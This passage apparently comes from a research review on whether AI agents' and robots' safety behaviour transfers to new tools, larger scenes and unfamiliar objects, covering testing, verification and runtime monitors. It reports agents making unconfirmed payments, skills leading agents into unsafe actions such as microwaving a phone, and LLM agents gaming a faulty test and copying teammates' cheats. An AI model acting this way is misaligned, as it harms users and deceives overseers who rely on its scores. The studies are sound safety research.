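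Unconfirmed calls in the shop also rose after fine-tuning for three other small models, from 1 to 45, from 2 to 6, and from 2 to 39. These increases are harder to interpret because the models had completed only a minority of the shop tasks before fine-tuning, and so had fewer opportunities to break the rule.

The number of tools mattered less than their kind. In another test, Qwen3-4B had its office tools plus six unfamiliar ones that the tasks did not require. Violations of the safety rules fell from 0.15 per task before fine-tuning to less than 0.005 afterwards. But ignoring an unnecessary tool is easier than using a new one safely. Neither test covers the translation-tool case, in which the agent has a good reason to use one new tool added to a familiar set.

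Separate safety components have transferred better. Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *ToolSafe*, trained a model to check proposed tool calls and tested it on largely different tools. In seven new domains from a collection that had also supplied training data, it caught 94% of the unsafe or doubtful calls and classified 95% of all calls correctly. In two collections not used in training, it caught 97% and 89% of the unsafe or doubtful calls and classified 85% and 92% of all calls correctly. Dai, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Reassembling Distributed Risk*, trained a safety component on file-system tasks and found that its protection largely carried over to eight other tool domains. These components had to recognise harmful actions, while the shop agent also had to stop at the right moment to ask the user.

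### Safety training that survives later training

Further training does not always weaken safe behavior. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) uses ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 tasks in which one language model simulates the tools and another scores the agent's safety and helpfulness. Most of the requests are legitimate but risky. For example, when a user asks the agent to increase a patient's medication without giving the new dose, a careful agent asks for the dose instead of guessing.

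Plaut trained four open models to prefer safer runs and then to prefer more helpful ones. The share of the safety gain that survived is

(S_both − S_helpful) / (S_safe − S_helpful),

where each S is the average safety score after training on both goals in turn, on helpfulness alone or on safety alone. If these scores were 2.26, 1.0 and 2.5, for instance, 84% of the gain would have survived. The measured average was also 84%, with results for individual models between 64% and 105%. In the opposite order, only 4% to 11% of the helpfulness gain survived later safety training.

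This result shows persistence through further training, but not transfer to new tools. Plaut randomly split the tasks into 72 for training and 72 for testing without reserving any tools for the test, so the same tools could appear in both halves. The result is therefore compatible with the failure in the shop, since that trained habit held in new office tasks with familiar tools but not with unfamiliar ones.

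Part of the lasting safety may also come from the agents doing less. Across all the training schemes, safety gains came with roughly proportional losses in helpfulness, although the training data included runs that scored well on both. Plaut also acknowledges that safety may have survived the helpfulness training because that training was ineffective.

### Harmless instructions that make harmful actions easier

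Developers can also change an agent's behaviour without training by giving it skills, which are reusable written instructions for jobs such as publishing a web page or recovering from a failed upload. Skills make existing actions easier, including those that a rule forbids, without adding new types of action.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?*, tested five models on three benchmarks covering online tools, computer use and a simulated household. Most of the skills came from successful runs on harmless tasks, and none contained malicious instructions. On average, the skills raised the success rate on harmless tasks by 10.3 percentage points and the share of harmful requests that led to an unsafe action by the same amount. In one enforcement failure, an agent that had refused to microwave a phone without skills put the phone in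 the microwave and switched it on when given a skill, even though it had recognised the danger.

Zhang and colleagues also compared individual runs. The counts match those of one model, Qwen3-30B. The agent handled 151 harmful requests safely without skills, but took an unsafe action on 50 of these when it had skills. Another 165 runs were unsafe without skills, and 11 of these became safe with skills. In 24 of the 50 newly unsafe runs, the agent did not finish the harmful task, so a test that counted only completed tasks would have missed those runs.

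The effect depended on how relevant the skills were. On average, 53% of runs were unsafe with skills that matched the request, compared with 43% with randomly chosen skills, which was about the same as with no skills. With unrelated text of the same length, 39% were unsafe, so a longer prompt does not explain the increase.

The content of the skills also mattered. For Qwen3-30B, the share of harmful requests that led to an unsafe action was:

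| Text supplied to the agent | Household | Online tools | Computer use |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% | 22.8% | 53.8% |
| Full skill | 86.7% | 30.7% | 66.2% |
| Skill without its step-by-step procedure | 67.3% | 16.8% | 58.5% |
| Skill without its description | 78.7% | 35.6% | 64.6% |
| Record of the original run | 70.7% | 24.8% | 60.0% |

Removing the procedure brought the rate close to or below that of an agent without skills. Removing the description had mixed effects. The record of a successful run did less harm than the skill distilled from it, but the two differ in length, wording and structure, so the experiment can't show which difference matters.

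Revising the skills for 100 rounds, based only on harmless tasks, raised the success rate on such tasks by another 9.6 points but also raised the share of unsafe runs by another 4.9 points. A separate check of each proposed call reduced Qwen3-30B's share of unsafe runs to 44%, 7% and 20% on the three benchmarks, and the agent still completed more harmless tasks than it had without skills.

All these unsafe runs began with a harmful request. The study shows that relevant instructions can weaken an agent's refusals, but not that they cause violations in ordinary work.

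### Other agents as part of the scene

Agents also work in teams and read one another's output. Adding agents to a team is a count shift, but it may also expose each agent to more bad examples. The total number of agents and the number whose output each agent reads can have different effects, just as the total number of objects and the number nearby can in physical crowding.

Vaid (2026) measured both in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. The agents worked on programming problems with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. Their instructions told them not to write code for specific test cases and to report any task they could not complete. Agents cheated by making the faulty test pass anyway, a form of reward hacking, which means earning a good score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring.

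In networks of 256 agents, each agent saw the previous work of six neighbours, and Vaid planted one agent that always cheated. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

Team size alone had almost no effect on cheating. When agents had no teammates' work to look at, none of 155 cheated in teams of 7, and two of 159 cheated in teams of 256. An apparent team effect in an earlier experiment appears to have come from an extra sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. In that experiment, 33% of agents in teams of 4 and 16 cheated before they had seen any work, compared with 7% of agents working alone. Lone agents given the extra sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while agents in teams without it cheated in 4 of 68.

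Vaid did not assign cheating neighbours at random in every round, so the network comparison does not prove that contact caused the cheating. Smaller experiments, in which Vaid controlled what each agent saw, provide stronger evidence. One accepted cheat in the team's record raised the share of cheating agents from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model in the networks, and from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Cheating also depended on the task. On a second problem in the networks, no other agent cheated in 3,055 runs, even though the planted agent did.

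Rejecting a cheat did not stop others from copying it. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them also cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked better. In the networks, 12% of agents cheated after three rounds with warnings, compared with 30% without. A warning helped much less once the cheat was recorded as accepted.

The effect also carried over to new problems within the same conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on the next problem, where no teammates' work was visible, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

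Team size can still matter indirectly if every agent sees everyone's work, because small chances of cheating add up, as small chances of missing a hazard do. If each agent has an independent 1% chance of cheating without having seen another agent do so, an agent with six teammates has a 6% chance of seeing at least one of them cheat, and an agent with 255 teammates has a 92% chance.

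## Testing before deployment: new combinations, larger scenes and fault search

Kovalenko and Redchych found the unconfirmed payments in the online shop because they had kept every shop tool out of training. A test can reveal a transfer failure only if its scenes differ from the training scenes in the relevant way, so developers have to choose whether to hold back combinations of familiar parts, larger scenes, or whole types of object from training.

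### Holding back combinations

Suppose a robot may meet cups at three fill levels, five types of object and four positions for each object. That makes 60 combinations, but five training scenes can include every fill level, object type and position. A compositional split uses some combinations for training and others for testing. If the robot has practised with full cups near bowls and empty cups near laptops, the test includes full cups near laptops.

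A well-known early example is SCAN (2018), a benchmark in which networks turn commands such as "walk twice" into sequences of actions. In one split, the training data contained "jump" only as a command on its own, and the test data contained combinations such as "jump twice". Networks that did well when test commands were chosen at random mostly failed on this split.

*AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to world models, networks that predict what will happen after an action. In the training task, Push-T, expert recordings show an agent moving to a block and pushing it into place. In one test task, Avoid-T, the same agent must steer around the block. Every position and movement is familiar from the recordings, but in them an agent far from the block nearly always moves towards it. A model can therefore do well in training by predicting that the agent approaches the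 block, whatever the action. A planner that relies on such a model can't identify which actions keep clear of the block.

Nam and colleagues checked each group of features separately to confirm that only the combinations were new. All test values had to lie within the training range, and at least 95% had to pass two further checks for unusual values. The models still predicted and planned worse in the new tasks, even when they received exact positions instead of images, so recognition errors alone can't explain the decline. Nam and colleagues measured only prediction error and planning success, so their results don't show whether a failed plan hit the block or didn't arrive.

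### Unseen instructions that contain a safety rule

Guo, İşik and colleagues (2026), in *SpecRLBench*, do make this distinction. Their robots receive each task as a formula in temporal logic, for example

¬green U ((blue ∨ magenta) ∧ (¬green U yellow)),

where ¬ means "not", ∨ "or", ∧ "and" and U "until". The robot must avoid the green region until it reaches a blue or magenta one, and then avoid green until it reaches yellow. An episode can end with the formula satisfied, with a violation, or with neither when time runs out.

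The test formulas differed from those in training, and many required longer sequences. The table shows the percentage of successes followed by the percentage of violations, for a robot moving among coloured zones and for a robot arm:

| Method | Zones, familiar formulas | Zones, unseen formulas | Arm, familiar formulas | Arm, unseen formulas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 58 / 21 | 4 / 40 | 37 / 13 | 0 / 53 |
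| GCRL-LTL | 85 / 9 | 63 / 11 | 90 / 10 | 82 / 17 |
| RAD-embeddings | 92 / 6 | 69 / 15 | 96 / 1 | 75 / 2 |
| DeepLTL | 84 / 9 | 71 / 13 | 98 / 1 | 95 / 2 |
| GenZ-LTL | 98 / 1 | 96 / 1 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 |

With unseen formulas for the arm, GCRL-LTL succeeded more often than RAD-embeddings, but it broke the rule in 17% of episodes, compared with 2% for RAD-embeddings. In most of the episodes where RAD-embeddings failed, the arm stopped making progress. A benchmark that reported only success would have ranked GCRL-LTL higher despite its more frequent violations.

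GenZ-LTL transferred best. It gives the policy one subgoal at a time and treats the regions to avoid as a hard constraint. An unseen formula then becomes a series of mostly familiar steps, which probably explains much of GenZ-LTL's advantage.

Some of the extra violations may come from longer episodes. In the zones, DeepLTL's successful runs took 273 steps with familiar formulas and 565 with unseen ones. If the risk per step stayed the same, a violation rate of 9% would rise to about 18%, more than the measured 13%. These results are therefore not evidence that DeepLTL followed the constraint less reliably at each step, and a fair comparison needs a violation rate per step as well as per episode.

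Tasks that never end are a harder test. When the robot had to keep returning to the blue and green regions without ever entering yellow or magenta ones, GCRL-LTL violated the rule in 46% of episodes, DeepLTL in 34% and GenZ-LTL in 4%. Formulas with more regions to avoid also led to many more violations, except with GenZ-LTL, whose success rate fell instead.

SpecRLBench has 19 variants of its environments, some with moving regions or limited sensing. In one test, Guo, İşik and colleagues ran policies trained with a single agent in scenes with two agents. When each agent had its own task, GenZ-LTL satisfied both tasks in 80% of episodes and violated a rule in 6%, compared with 63% and 19% for DeepLTL. These figures cover only the coloured regions, not collisions between the agents.

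LIBERO-Safety and ManiGuard also record violations separately, but most tests of scaling in planning measure only whether the system completes its task.

### Drawing a curve for each kind of change

To find out which change a policy can't handle, testers can keep its weights fixed and vary one property of the scene at a time. For the cup rule, the tests might look like this:

| Change | What varies | What stays the same |
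|---|---|---|
| Count | 2 to 40 devices | Spacing, types and length of the cup's route |
| Density | Spacing from 100 cm down to 25 cm | Number and types of devices, length of the route |
| Combination | A phone lies on a laptop instead of beside it | Number and types of devices |
| Kind | A hearing aid takes the place of one laptop | Everything else |

Each test needs three curves, showing how often the system's safety estimate disagrees with the exact state of the simulator, how often the arm breaks the rule, and how often it delivers the cup. If violations rise while the estimates stay accurate, the problem is in enforcing the rule. If only deliveries fall, the problem is in completing the task. A conventional planner should check that each scene has a safe route.

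*Per-Domain Generalizing Policies* (Gros, Müller and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method for measuring how a policy's success rate changes with the number of objects. A program generates random problems of one size and runs the policy on them until the confidence interval for its success rate is narrow enough. It then moves to the next size, and stops when the success rate has stayed below a threshold for several sizes in a row. Older tests used fixed problem sets from planning competitions, which have large gaps between sizes and few problems of each size, so the measured success rates were mostly 0% or 100%. With the new method, the curve for Blocksworld showed a gradual decline.

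They also used larger problems to choose which version of a network to keep. Training produces a new version after every pass through the data. Gros and colleagues compared three ways of choosing among versions from the same training run: the smallest error on a fixed set of problems, the most problems solved in a fixed set, and the most solved as the problems kept growing. The table shows the largest number of objects each chosen version could handle before its success rate stayed below the threshold:

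| Domain | Smallest error | Most solved, fixed set | Most solved, growing problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 56 | 24 | 59 |
| Ferry | 107 | 57 | 148 |
| Transport | 23 | 37 | 67 |
| Gripper | 40 | 27 | 74 |
| Logistics | 13 | 15 | 29 |

Choosing among versions by testing them on progressively larger problems gave the best result in all nine domains tested. So two versions from one training run can differ by a factor of two or more in how far they transfer, and a fixed set of slightly larger problems may not reveal which is better.

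Gros and colleagues note that the method works for any property of a run, so testers could also use it to estimate violation rates. Those estimates would need much narrower confidence intervals. A margin of five percentage points is acceptable for a success rate of 70% but useless for a violation rate of 1%.

Problems with the same total number of objects can also have them in different proportions. In Childsnack, a domain about serving sandwiches, a problem with 20 objects may have one child and 13 sandwiches, or four children and four sandwiches. A curve that plots how well a safety rule holds as the number of objects grows should therefore keep the proportions fixed, and separate tests should vary them.

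### Generating the scenes that nobody tested

Even a precise curve averages over all scenes of one size, so it can miss a rare group in which the policy nearly always fails. Müller, Rudolph and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Instance Generators in PDDL Planning*, built a tool for testing such groups. The user describes the group in logic, and a language model writes a program that generates matching problems. Other software checks every problem against the description and returns any errors to the language model, which corrects the program. Each program took ten minutes to produce.

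Müller and colleagues compared two policies for Satellite, a domain about scheduling observations from space. One was a graph neural network, and the other was a program written by a language model. Both solved 80–100% of ordinary problems with 10 to 100 objects. The researchers then generated problems in which every satellite started with an instrument switched on. The neural network still solved nearly all of them, but the program's success rate dropped sharply. The program's training problems had never included this situation, and its code had a bug that could make it fail if any instrument was already on.

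Generators can also increase the number of objects without making the task longer. On ordinary Transport problems, the success rates of two small language models, GPT-5.4 nano and mini, quickly fell to almost zero as the problems grew. Müller and colleagues then generated problems with one package to deliver, a vehicle beside it and a destination at most two roads away. Three or four actions were always enough, however many other objects there were. The mini model solved more than 75% of these problems at every size, while the nano model stayed below 50%. The mini model could evidently ignore many irrelevant objects, so its failure on ordinary problems must have come largely from the longer tasks.

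For the tray of cups, a useful group would be the scenes where every lid is on a cup and some cup has no lid, because the correct rule and the mistaken one disagree in all of them. Somebody has to think of the group first, as with the reversed ratio in Keys and Chests. Müller and colleagues suggest that future tools could derive candidate groups from problems a planner has already failed.

### Finding the action that caused a violation

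Once a test has produced a violation, developers need to know whether the policy could have avoided it. *Debugging a Policy* (2022) introduced the principle that a failure is a bug only if another policy would have done better. Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues (2025) applied this principle to safety in *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning*. They call a state safe if some policy can avoid every violation from then on, whatever the random outcomes. A fault is an action of the tested policy that may lead from a safe state to an unsafe one.

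One of their test domains has a truck that drives along a line and must not pass the end. It can change its speed by one unit per step. Suppose that its brakes always work and that it changes speed before it moves. From speed 3 it then needs 2 + 1 + 0 = 3 cells to stop. The table follows one run:

| Step | Cells left | Speed | Cells needed to stop | State | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 1 | Safe | Accelerate |
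| 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 | Safe | Keep speed |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | Safe | Keep speed (fault) |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 | Unsafe | Brake |

The truck passes the end while braking. Braking was the right choice but came one step too late, so the fault is in step 3. If the run had started with one cell left and a speed of 3, the policy could not have stopped the truck in time, and the run would contain no fault.

The search for faults has three stages:

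1. A fuzzer, a program that looks for inputs that cause failures, runs the policy many times. Where chance decides what happens next, it favours outcomes that bring the state closer to a violation.
2. When a run ends in a violation, a search program examines the states along the way and looks for another policy that would have stayed safe.
3. The program works backwards through the run, reusing earlier results, to find each action that led from a safe state to an unsafe one.

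Any run that starts in a safe state and ends in a violation must contain at least one fault, because at some point the system moves from a safe state to an unsafe one. It can contain several if a lucky outcome returns the system to a safe state between faults.

Jain and colleagues found at least one fault in 86% of the runs with violations, and almost always exactly one. The other runs must have begun in an unsafe state or exceeded the limits of the search. For most faults, the program found a safe alternative in a fraction of a second, often because the system could stay safe by repeating a short cycle of actions.

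The search can take far longer in other domains. Schmalz and Jain (2026), in *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems*, constructed a task with 20 layers and only 42 states in which the best earlier algorithm has to follow about a million paths. Their own algorithm avoids this by improving a candidate policy in rounds:

1. Starting from the state in question, follow the candidate policy through all possible outcomes.
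2. If an action can lead to a state already known to be unsafe, try another action. If every action can, mark the present state as unsafe too.
3. Repeat until a round meets no unsafe state, which proves the starting state safe, or until the starting state itself is marked as unsafe.

Every inconclusive round marks at least one more state, so there can't be more rounds than states. On the earlier benchmarks, the new algorithm was about as fast as the old one. In a version of the game Flappy Bird, where a bird must dodge obstacles indefinitely, the new algorithm's advantage in proving states safe grew exponentially with the size of the problem. Schmalz and Jain solved almost all their problems within a second, including some with up to 80 variables.

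Fault search needs a model of every possible outcome, and its results depend on which outcomes the model includes. If the model includes the possibility that the truck's brakes fail at every attempt, no moving truck counts as safe, and the fault is the moment the truck first drove off. The definition of a fault also ignores whether the truck completes its task, so a truck that never moves has no faults.

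A fault shows when the policy went wrong but not why. Testers can look up the system's safety estimate at that step to tell a judgement failure from an enforcement failure.

When no such model exists, a fuzzer can search for failures using only a simulator. The fuzzer examined in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* (2025) keeps a pool of starting scenes and alters those that exposed a weakness or led to unfamiliar states. This finds failures but doesn't establish whether they were avoidable.

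### Cheap tests of consistency

Testers often don't know the right answer for a new scene, but they may know how the answers for two scenes should be related. Metamorphic testing checks such relations. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2025) gives the example of a program that computes factorials. Without knowing any correct value, a tester can check that the result for n + 1 equals (n + 1) times the result for n.

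A lifted rule implies several relations of this kind. For the cup rule, they include:

| Change to the scene | What should happen | Error it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Rename or reorder the devices | Same verdict | Dependence on names or list positions |
| Add a bowl three metres away | Same verdict | Small signals from harmless objects that add up |
| Duplicate a laptop three metres away | Same verdict | Dilution of the nearest device's signal |
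| Move the nearest device closer | An unsafe verdict stays unsafe | A wrong relation between distance and danger |

Duplicating only the distant laptop would reveal dilution in a network that takes a mean, but duplicating every object in the scene would not. The duplication test is invalid for rules that count objects, such as "at most two cups on the tray". Testers should compare the numerical safety estimates as well as the verdicts, because an estimate that drifts with each added laptop reveals a problem before the verdict changes.

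*Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots* (2026) describes similar tests for learned policies. One requires a robot's path to stay the same when testers add objects far from its target. Others replace a verb in the instruction with a synonym or change the lighting. But a changed path may be only a small, harmless detour.

Christakis, Eniser and colleagues (2022), in *Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models*, tested a policy that lands a simulated spacecraft. Lowering the ground gives the craft more time, so it should not reduce the number of safe landings. They compared ten landings at each of two ground heights, using the same random events for both. The policy violated both this relation and the reverse one for raised ground, and the tests found 3,459 distinct failures.

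This kind of relation can also prove that a failure was avoidable. Suppose an arm carries a cup safely past ten devices. If a tester removes one device, the same route is still safe, so a collision in the easier scene must be the policy's error. Eisenhut, Torralba and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing*, automated the search for such pairs of states in planning problems. Their software calculates how much easier one state is than another and reports a bug when the policy's costs don't reflect the difference. It found bugs much faster than methods that search for a better plan. It compares plan costs, so it would need adapting to check safety rules.

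*Gimitest* (2026), which presents a tool for testing policies, stresses that satisfying such relations is necessary but not sufficient for correctness. A filter that classifies every scene as safe passes all four tests in the table.

### Proofs for one size and for every size

Testing checks a sample of scenes, while formal verification tries to prove a statement about all scenes of some kind. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) distinguishes proofs about a single decision from proofs about whole runs. A proof about a single decision might show that a robot never drives forward when an obstacle is directly ahead, for any sensor error up to a given limit. Even this problem is NP-hard, so an exact method's running time can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Faster methods calculate bounds on the network's outputs,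 but the bounds may be too loose to show whether the statement is true.

Proofs about whole runs must also include the environment. The calculated bounds then loosen with each step, which limits how many time steps a proof can cover. Marzari and colleagues list tools for several types of network, but none specifically for graph neural networks.

These proofs usually apply to a fixed number of inputs, so a proof for five devices doesn't cover six. A cutoff result removes this restriction. It shows that if a property holds for every scene with up to c objects, it holds for scenes of any size, so only the scenes with up to c objects need checking.

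The cutoff is k for a lifted rule that forbids certain groups of k objects, if the system checks every group separately and raises an alarm when any check fails. If the system wrongly accepts a large scene, some group of k objects in it breaks the rule but passed its check. That group would also pass in a scene containing nothing else, so testing every scene of k objects would have exposed the error. The same argument works for false alarms. The cutoff is one device for the cup rule and three substances for the storage cabinet.

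This proof works if the system combines its checks by taking their maximum, but not if it uses a mean or softmax attention. The earlier network that took a mean would pass every test with up to 33 objects and still miss a single hazard in any larger scene. The proof also assumes that other objects don't affect the check on a group, which is false if one device hides another from the camera.

A cutoff for judgement doesn't guarantee that a safe action exists. For example, tests with two agents would have missed the three-agent conflict on the straight track.

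The locality condition in the GCBF+ theorem provides a large cutoff for moving teams. With the published dimensions and no obstacles, at most (1.05/0.05)² = 441 agents fit within twice the sensing radius without colliding, so a proof for all neighbourhoods of up to 441 agents would cover teams of any size. No algorithm can decide for every system whether a property holds at all sizes, so each cutoff needs its own proof.

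### What violation-free runs can prove

Without a proof, developers have to rely on statistics. If a system violates a rule with probability p in each run, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no violation in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

| Runs without a violation | 32 | 96 | 300 | 3,000 |
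|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violation rate still possible | 8.9% | 3.1% | 1.0% | 0.1% |

A robot that completes 96 runs without a violation could still have a violation rate of about 3%. At that rate, it would have a 95% chance of at least one violation in its next 100 runs.

The runs also have to be independent samples of the same system. The 96 runs per setting in the GCBF+ experiments came from three separately trained policies, so a violation-free record could only have bounded each policy's violation rate at about 9%. Similarly, 1,024 agents in one simulation do not count as 1,024 runs, because a single traffic jam can endanger many of them at once.

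Testing several kinds of scene weakens the conclusion further. Suppose a developer tests twelve combinations of object count, density and type, with 96 violation-free runs for each. The upper limit on each combination's violation rate has to rise from 3.1% to about 5.5% for all twelve limits to hold together with 95% confidence. Each limit also applies only to scenes drawn in the same way as those in its test, so three thousand violation-free runs along an open bench put no limit on the violation rate at a crowded one.

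## Detecting transfer failures during operation

Test results apply only to scenes like those tested, so a deployed system needs to detect when its surroundings have changed, or when it is about to break a rule even though they haven't. A runtime monitor is a program that checks for these conditions while the system runs and raises an alarm when a measurement crosses a threshold.

### Unfamiliar, uncertain or close to a violation

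Some monitors measure how much a scene differs from the training scenes. Others measure how uncertain the system's safety estimate is, or how close the system is to a violation. In the cup example, each of these signals can occur without the others:

| Signal | Scene |
|---|---|
| Unfamiliar scene | The bench holds 30 bowls of a new design. The only device is a metre from the cup, and the system measures that distance correctly. |
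| Uncertain estimate | A phone lies half hidden behind a box, as in many training scenes. Estimates of its distance from the cup range from 12 to 30 cm. The cup is standing still, 25 cm away. |
| Approaching violation | The cup is 14 cm from a familiar laptop in full view and moving towards it too fast to stop in time. |

The robot can ignore the bowls, but it should look at the phone from another angle and immediately move the cup away from the laptop. If a monitor merges all three signals into one anomaly score, the robot can't determine from that score which response to choose.

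*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) makes a related distinction for vision systems, between inputs that are unlike the training data and inputs that the model gets wrong. A model may handle an unfamiliar image well and fail on a familiar one, so unfamiliarity is only a rough indicator of error.

A violation can also happen without any of the three signals. If the vision system confidently labels a hearing aid as a pebble, the scene looks ordinary, the estimates agree, and the nearest known device is far away.

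### Monitors for objects

The simplest monitor compares the scene with limits taken from training. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, point out that safety guarantees can't be assumed to hold outside a system's operational design domain, the conditions for which engineers designed it. For the cup rule, the limits could be the largest number of objects in any training scene and the largest number within 30 cm of the cup. GCBF+ agents that train in teams of eight never have more than seven other agents in range, so a monitor could raise an alarm when an eighth comes into range.

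An unknown-type score measures how far an object's visual features lie from those of the nearest training objects. Each object needs its own score, because an average over the scene would hide one unfamiliar hearing aid among 20 familiar laptops.

Engineers can also train several critics on the same data from different random starting weights. The critics tend to agree where the data determine the answer and to differ elsewhere. If four critics estimate the safety margin at 6, 5, 7 and −2 cm, the average of 4 cm looks safe, but their disagreement is a reason for caution. But critics can all make the same mistake. If every training scene had as many lids as cups, all four may have learned the wrong rule about lids.

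Two further monitors check the constraint during use. One checks whether the actual change in the barrier function satisfies the barrier inequality, and the other reports when the filter's solver finds no permitted action.

| Monitor | Shifts it can catch | Failures it can warn of |
|---|---|---|
| Count and density limits | Count, density | Judgement and enforcement |
| Unknown-type score | Kind | Judgement |
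| Disagreement among critics | Composition, kind, sometimes density | Judgement |
| Barrier inequality | Density, and agents that move in a new way | Enforcement |
| Action solver | Density | Enforcement |

The last two depend on a correct barrier function, so they don't react to a hearing aid that the function ignores. A robot that waits forever may trigger none of the five, so it also needs a timer that raises an alarm when the robot stops getting closer to its goal.

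### Treating uncertainty as a hazard

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, built disagreement into a safety filter. Their filter learns from futures that a world model predicts, which can be wrong. In one example, a simulated car had to avoid a region absent from the training images. When the world model predicted a drive into that region, the car jumped to a safe place in the next predicted image. That image looked familiar, so checking only the predicted images would have missed the error. The filter therefore checks each transition, meaning the current state together with the action.

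Several small networks predict the next state, each giving an average and a spread. The disagreement u is high when their predictions differ. If all the networks predict the same wide spread, as they might for a wobbling block, u stays low, because the outcome is random and more training data would not make it predictable. The filter then replaces the safety margin h with

h′ = min{ h, κ · (u_max − u) },

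where κ is a positive constant and u_max is a threshold. When u exceeds u_max, h′ is negative, and the filter treats the uncertain state as a violation. It uses the same kind of reachability calculation as Tabbara and colleagues' filter, so it steers away from uncertain states before it reaches them.

In a test with the simulated car, all 1,000 training runs stayed out of the forbidden region. The filter still correctly classified 95% of unsafe states and 93% of safe ones, but with a slightly higher u_max it correctly classified only 43% of the unsafe states.

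Seo and colleagues also tested a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three while the top block stayed on the bottom one. The table shows the results from 1,000 starting positions:

| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Known hazards only | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Known hazards and disagreement | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| The same, without separating out randomness | 54% | 18% | 28% |

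Adding disagreement to the filter cut the failure rate by a third, but more of the avoided failures became unfinished runs than safe successes. With disagreement, the filter overrode the arm in 38% of steps, compared with 7% when it considered only known hazards. The test covered unfamiliar situations but used the same kind of blocks as in training. The method assumes that the robot starts in a familiar, safe state and that no visual distractions appear later. The second assumption fails if someone puts a hearing aid on the bench during a run.

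### Choosing the alarm threshold

Conformal prediction sets a threshold like u_max from recorded runs. To calibrate a monitor for the cup robot, an engineer could proceed as follows:

1. Choose a score, such as the largest disagreement among the critics during a run, in centimetres.
2. Record the score in N = 19 safe runs that were not part of training.
3. Choose an acceptable rate of false alarms, such as ε = 10%.
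4. Compute k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉ = ⌈20 × 0.9⌉ = 18, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.
5. Sort the scores and use the 18th smallest as the threshold. If the five highest are 2.6, 2.9, 3.1, 3.8 and 5.2 cm, the threshold is 3.8 cm.

The proof assumes only that the 19 recorded runs and the new run are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 20 is equally likely. The new run's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 20. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks 19th or 20th, which has a probability of 2/20, or 10%.

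The 10% false-alarm rate is an average over all the sets of 19 runs that the engineer might have recorded. There is about an 8% chance that the set actually recorded gives a true rate above 20%. An average rate of 1% would require at least 99 runs. Each run counts as one sample because consecutive moments within a run depend on one another. Seo and colleagues also calibrate on whole runs.

This procedure limits false alarms but doesn't guarantee that the monitor catches any failures. Even a monitor that produced random scores would meet the 10% limit. To limit missed alarms, developers have to calibrate on unsafe runs. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (Feldman, Harp and colleagues, 2025) calibrates a monitor on 50 simulated flights that exceeded a limit on sideways acceleration. The monitor has to warn the pilot 0.25 seconds before the violation. In tests on 500 further flights,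 the share of missed warnings stayed below the chosen limit. The guarantee applies to a real aircraft only if that aircraft behaves like a random draw from the simulated ones.

Changing the number or kind of objects breaks exchangeability. If all 19 calibration runs had two devices on the desk, a run with 20 devices does not come from the same distribution, so the limit on false alarms no longer applies. A limit on missed alarms would fail for the same reason.

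### False alarms in larger scenes

Suppose a monitor gives each object an unfamiliarity score and raises an alarm when the highest score exceeds a threshold. Every extra object adds another chance of a false alarm, as with small recognition errors. Take a threshold that gives 5% false alarms in scenes of five harmless objects, and assume that the scores are independent and normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An unfamiliar hazard has a mean score of 3 and the same spread:

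| Objects in the scene | 5 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms with the five-object threshold | 5% | 19% | 40% | 64% |
| False alarms with a separate threshold for each size | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Chance that the hazard's score exceeds the separate threshold | 75% | 58% | 47% | 39% |

Calibrating separately for each scene size restores the false-alarm rate, but the higher thresholds make missed hazards more likely. Reducing both false alarms and missed hazards requires a score that separates hazards from harmless objects more clearly. Each size also needs its own calibration runs, at least 19 for a 5% limit on false alarms. The count limit should raise the alarm for any scene larger than those in the calibration data. Calibration by size doesn't correct for crowding or new types of object in a scene of the same size.

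The same problem affects monitors that estimate the distance to a violation. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) predicts several safety margins from camera images and subtracts a calibrated error from each. If every estimated distance is within 2 cm of the truth, the smallest estimate is within 2 cm of the true smallest distance. One calibration therefore covers any combination of the chosen conditions joined by "and" and "or". The monitors met the guarantee on recorded Waymo driving data, but the guarantee requires a fixed list of conditions and exchangeable episodes. If the number of devices increased, the largest error among the estimates would tend to increase too.

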